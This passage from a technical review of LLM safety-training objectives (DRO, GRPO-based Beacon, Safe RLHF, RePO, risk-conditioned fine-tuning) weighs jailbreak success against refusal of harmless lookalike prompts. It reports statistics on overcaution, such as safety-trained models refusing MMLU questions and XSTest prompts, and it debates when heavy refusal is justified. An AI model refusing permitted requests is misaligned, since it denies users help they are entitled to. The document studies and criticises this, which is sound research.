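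*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind without DRO. Its method trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests even when the internal features that normally produce refusals are removed, and the paper warns that this could make the model refuse indiscriminately. The training data combine 5,000 harmful prompts with 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) uses a similar mix of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 examples from XSTest.

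An average can hide the errors a developer wants to prevent. The XSTest prompts make up about 4% of the harmless data in *Fail-Closed Alignment*, so a model that refused all of them and answered everything else would refuse only about 4% of its harmless training prompts. Giving these prompts more weight would help, but if they are also in the test set, the test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar prompts.

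Safety training can make models refuse even ordinary questions. Xhonneux and colleagues gave their models 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The original Zephyr-7B refused none, but the version trained with CAT refused 217, even though its training included harmless conversations. The smaller Phi-3 refused 20 after CAT but only two after CAPO, which uses no harmless data but penalises large changes from the original model. A helpfulness term is therefore not always enough to prevent these refusals, and limiting how much the model changes may sometimes work better.

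### Lookalikes as a group in the uncertainty set

A developer can also make lookalikes one of the groups in the worst-case search. If c is the cost of answering a jailbreak relative to refusing a lookalike, and the two losses are error rates, the objective is

$$
\min_\theta\;\max\big\{\,c\,L_{\text{jailbreak}}(\theta),\;L_{\text{lookalike}}(\theta)\,\big\}.
$$

Refusing everything no longer minimises the robust term, because the loss on lookalikes would then be 1. This holds however rare lookalikes are in the data. But the developer still has to choose c, the penalty for answering a jailbreak relative to refusing a lookalike. A model that can't tell the two groups apart refuses with probability c/(1 + c), which is 50% when the errors are penalised equally and 99% when answering a jailbreak is penalised 99 times as heavily.

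None of the experiments described so far tested this design. Gupta and colleagues mixed lookalikes into the training data with ordinary weights, which reduced overrefusal but let somewhat more attacks succeed. How they chose the lookalikes matters for anyone who wants to use a worst-case objective instead. They sampled four responses to each lookalike and kept the prompt only if the model had answered it at least once, since they needed an answer to train on. For Llama-3-8B, this kept 91% of the prompts.

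The model had refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. It refused all four times on 9% of the prompts, compared with about 0.1% if refusals had been spread evenly, so refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. The filter therefore removed the lookalikes that the model refused most reliably, which are the ones a worst-case objective would emphasise. Another model or a person could write the missing answers.

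The lookalikes also need to resemble the harmful prompts closely. If most jailbreaks in the data concern chemistry and most lookalikes concern history, training can lower both losses by teaching the model to refuse chemistry. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes the refusal boundary using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants. For jailbreaks, the pairs should also share a form, such as a role-play preamble. The labels need checking too, because DRO would emphasise any harmful prompt wrongly labelled as a lookalike.

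### Separate treatment of harmless prompts in GRPO

In reinforcement learning, developers can use different rewards and penalties for harmful and harmless prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Beacon, which builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization. Beacon doesn't search for a worst-case distribution, but its treatment of harmless prompts could be combined with DRO on the harmful ones.

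A reward model scores each answer for safety (r_s), usefulness (r_u) and honesty (r_o). For correctly formatted answers, the reward is

$$
R=\begin{cases}
r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt,}\\[2pt]
\min\!\big(r_s,\ \tfrac13(r_s+r_u+r_o)\big) & \text{for a harmless prompt.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 0.90 for safety, 0.10 for usefulness and 0.80 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. A reward for safety alone would favour the refusal. The formula for harmless prompts gives the refusal 0.60 and the answer 0.85.

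The other component is a penalty on harmless prompts for drifting from the original model:

$$
J_{\text{harmless}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}-\lambda_b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).
$$

Here J_GRPO is the usual GRPO objective, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_base is the model before safety training. If the penalty also applied to harmful prompts, it would pull the model back towards the unsafe answers that safety training is meant to remove.

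Chen and colleagues tested the two components on Qwen3-8B, which refused 0.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts before training.

| Treatment of harmless prompts | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---:|
| Neither component | 14.4% |
| Drift penalty only | 7.8% |
| Separate rewards only | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

Each component roughly halved overrefusal, and together they removed most of it. All four versions also used supervised training on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, which gives the model something to learn from when every answer it samples is unsafe. Adding that supervision had raised overrefusal from 10.2% to 14.4%.

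The ablation doesn't clearly show whether the two components affect safety. The paper defines its average safety error as the mean of three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate. For the version with neither component, it reports an average of 2.36%, but the refusals alone would contribute 3.6 points. The reported average, the refusal rate, or both must therefore use a different definition or contain an error.

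In an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO raised XSTest refusals from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon left them at 0.4%. Harmful answers were less common with Beacon than with GRPO on WildJailbreak (3.1% against 12.4%), but slightly more common on HarmBench (20.9% against 18.8%). Beacon's other components may account for much of the safety gain.

*Safety for Whom?* and *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, but this preserves existing mistakes. If the original model already refuses some lookalikes, as Llama-3-8B did, a drift penalty encourages it to keep refusing them. Separate rewards can counter this, but only if the model sometimes answers the prompt during training.

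### Constraints on the average and on every prompt

All these designs need an exchange rate between the two errors. A constraint lets the developer state an acceptable level of harm instead. Safe RLHF, a widely used method of this kind, trains one model to score helpfulness, r(x, y), and another to score the harm or "cost" of an answer, c(x, y). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

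$$
\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[c(x,y)]\le d .
$$

In practice, training maximises E[r − λ(c − d)], raising λ when the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. In the refusal example, requiring the model to answer at most half of the jailbreaks gives p = 0.5, a compromise that the mixture of average and worst-group losses did not produce.

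A model can satisfy a limit on average cost while still giving unsafe answers, because needlessly cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Suppose that any cost of zero or less counts as safe, and that a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds, although the second answer is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, nearly half of the initial model's answers were unsafe even though its average cost was already below the limit. Training with the average constraint then brought no further improvement in safety.

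#### How Rectified Policy Optimization works

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) requires c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. It replaces the cost with its positive part and maximises

$$
\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max\{c(x,y),0\}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).
$$

Negative costs are set to zero, so costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, and the safe answer can't offset the unsafe one. At each training step, the model answers a batch of prompts. For safe answers, the update uses only helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it uses (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ), which gives cost more weight relative to reward as λ grows. The penalty λ never falls, and it rises with the average positive cost until it reaches a fixed cap.

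This is closely related to DRO. Requiring the expected cost to stay below zero under every possible reweighting of the training prompts is the same as requiring it for each prompt separately. RePO goes further and applies the requirement to individual answers. Its penalty also resembles CVaR. Setting the threshold to zero and 1/α to λ in the threshold formula for CVaR gives RePO's penalty, λE[max{c, 0}], which is an upper bound on the mean cost over the worst fraction 1/λ of answers. With λ = 20, the penalty bounds the mean cost of the worst 5% of answers.

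The strict constraint is rarely met exactly, because a language model usually gives even very bad answers some small probability, which keeps the average positive cost above zero. In a long training run, λ would keep rising to its cap, and the developer's choice of cap would then set the balance between safety and helpfulness.

#### Results against Safe RLHF

Peng and colleagues trained two models on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. A cost model judged answers to that dataset's test prompts, and GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, most of them from outside the dataset.

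| Model | Method | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

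RePO was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models. With Safe RLHF, safe answers compensated for unsafe ones in the average. On Llama, the average cost was −6.92, well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of answers were unsafe.

The cost model may overstate the safety of both methods, because both were trained on its scores. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, and they show a similar advantage for RePO of 21 to 23 points. For Alpaca, the researchers used a released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own, so other differences in training may contribute to the advantage. They also did not measure how often the models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which matters more for overrefusal. A polite refusal satisfies the safety constraint on any prompt, so only the helpfulness reward discourages the model from refusing too often.

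#### Other ways to limit the tail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, requiring the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost threshold. This rules out offsetting a few terrible answers with many mild ones, but the constraint is only as strict as the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead addresses Safe RLHF's lack of a formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

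Subtracting a very large constant from the reward for unsafe answers is a simple way to forbid them. As the constant grows, the solution approaches that of the strict constraint, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO* that the gradients in preference training then explode or vanish. Their method edits the data instead. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it reverses the preference, and if both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair. A moderate penalty is then enough. Dropping pairs could weaken worst-case safety, because a prompt that drew two unsafe answers may be an effective jailbreak. A developer could keep such prompts by pairing one of the unsafe answers with a newly written refusal.

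### Setting the risk level after training

The designs above fix the balance during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model whose caution a deployer can adjust afterwards. The model receives the CVaR level α as an input along with the prompt, and training maximises

$$
\mathbb E_{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\alpha),
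$$

where G is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. CVaR here covers the worst answers to each prompt, so a lower α asks for more caution.

The researchers added five small sets of adjustments to the attention layers, and a small network turns the risk level α into a weight for each set. They trained with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested values in between. Describing the risk level in the prompt of a model without this training worked much less well.

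On a safety task with Llama-3.1-8B, the mean scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers were as follows, with higher scores meaning less harm:

| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Separate model for each tested level | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| One adjustable model, set to the tested level | 8.68 | 9.44 |

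The adjustable model matched separately trained ones, so the risk level can be set after training. But the table shows little reason to choose a loose setting. The model trained for the worst 10% of answers beat the one trained for the worst 90% on both measures. It trailed the adjustable model by only 0.19 points on the worst 80%, which is within one standard deviation.

A trade-off appeared when a small Pythia model continued film reviews in a positive tone. Training at α = 0.1 gave scores of 0.66 on the worst 20% and 0.79 on the worst 80%, while training at α = 0.9 gave 0.29 and 0.89. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so the 0.10 gain on the worst 80% at α = 0.9 is uncertain.

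Liu and colleagues scored answers only for harm, not for helpfulness or overrefusal, so their results show how much safety is lost at a looser setting but not whether helpfulness improves. On the safety task with the same Pythia model, raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the safety score on the worst 20% of answers from 8.55 to 6.12. One of the paper's examples suggests that this loss may bring no benefit. When asked how to poison someone, a larger Pythia model refused at every setting, but at α = 0.8 it added that such work needed professional supervision, which made the answer less safe and no more useful.

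An adjustable setting can also be misused, since anyone who can raise α can make the model less cautious. The paper recommends that deployers restrict the permitted range in high-stakes uses and log the values chosen. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a different method to move the choice to the time of use. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts how the model selects its words. The same concern about who controls the setting would apply.

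### How much helpfulness should a deployer give up?

Liu and colleagues think no single risk level suits every use. They suggest strict settings for medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management, and looser ones for casual conversation and creative writing. Other fields that use CVaR usually set the level by regulation or by comparing several values. Studies of energy systems, for example, often use values between 1% and 10%.

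The case for giving up a lot of helpfulness is that wrongly refusing a request usually does less harm than wrongly helping with one. A user who meets an unnecessary refusal can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but help with a serious attack may cause deaths. If a successful jailbreak becomes public, many people can copy it.

Unnecessary refusals, however, can cause serious harm. A patient who needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous, or an administrator trying to stop an intrusion, may have little time to look elsewhere. This complicates the advice to use strict settings in medicine. Developers should also count only the harm that an answer adds, which may be small if the information is easy to find. Because the worst outcomes are hard to estimate, a developer can justify almost any amount of refusal by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

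Part of this disagreement is about how bad each kind of error is, rather than about averages versus worst cases. Suppose a model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in a group where a fraction h are harmful, and answering a harmful prompt is c times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Refusing then has the lower average loss if c exceeds (1 − h)/h. With 1% harmful prompts, the threshold is 99. A ratio of 4 favours answering, but for help with a biological weapon, c is plausibly far above 99, so even average-loss training would favour refusal if the loss reflected severity. The distinctive argument for the worst case is that attackers can change h, so nobody can rely on it. It therefore seems more reasonable to accept many extra refusals for a few severe categories that attackers are likely to target than to apply one strict risk level to everything.

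#### Why both error rates are needed

A deployer needs both the attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate on lookalikes to make this judgement, because the ASR doesn't measure unnecessary refusals. Suppose that among a million requests, 100 are jailbreaks and 10,000 are lookalikes. A new training method lowers the ASR from 5% to 2% but raises refusals of lookalikes from 10% to 30%. It prevents three harmful answers and causes 2,000 unnecessary refusals, or about 670 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would only contain mild insults.

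Averaging the two errors into one score can still favor a model that refuses everything. Under Chen and colleagues' average, such a model would score 0% on the three harmful benchmarks and 100% on XSTest, for a safety error of 25%. That is lower than the 43.7% they report for an undefended seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and almost equal to the 24.9% for Qwen3-4B after ordinary GRPO.

Even when attack success rate (ASR) and refusal rate are reported separately, they can mislead if two methods balance safety and helpfulness differently. A method with a lower ASR and more refusals might be better trained or merely more cautious. To find out which, researchers can vary the weight on harmless prompts for each method and compare the ASRs at the same refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A method that still has the lower ASR is better at telling harmful prompts from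 harmless ones, at least on those tests.
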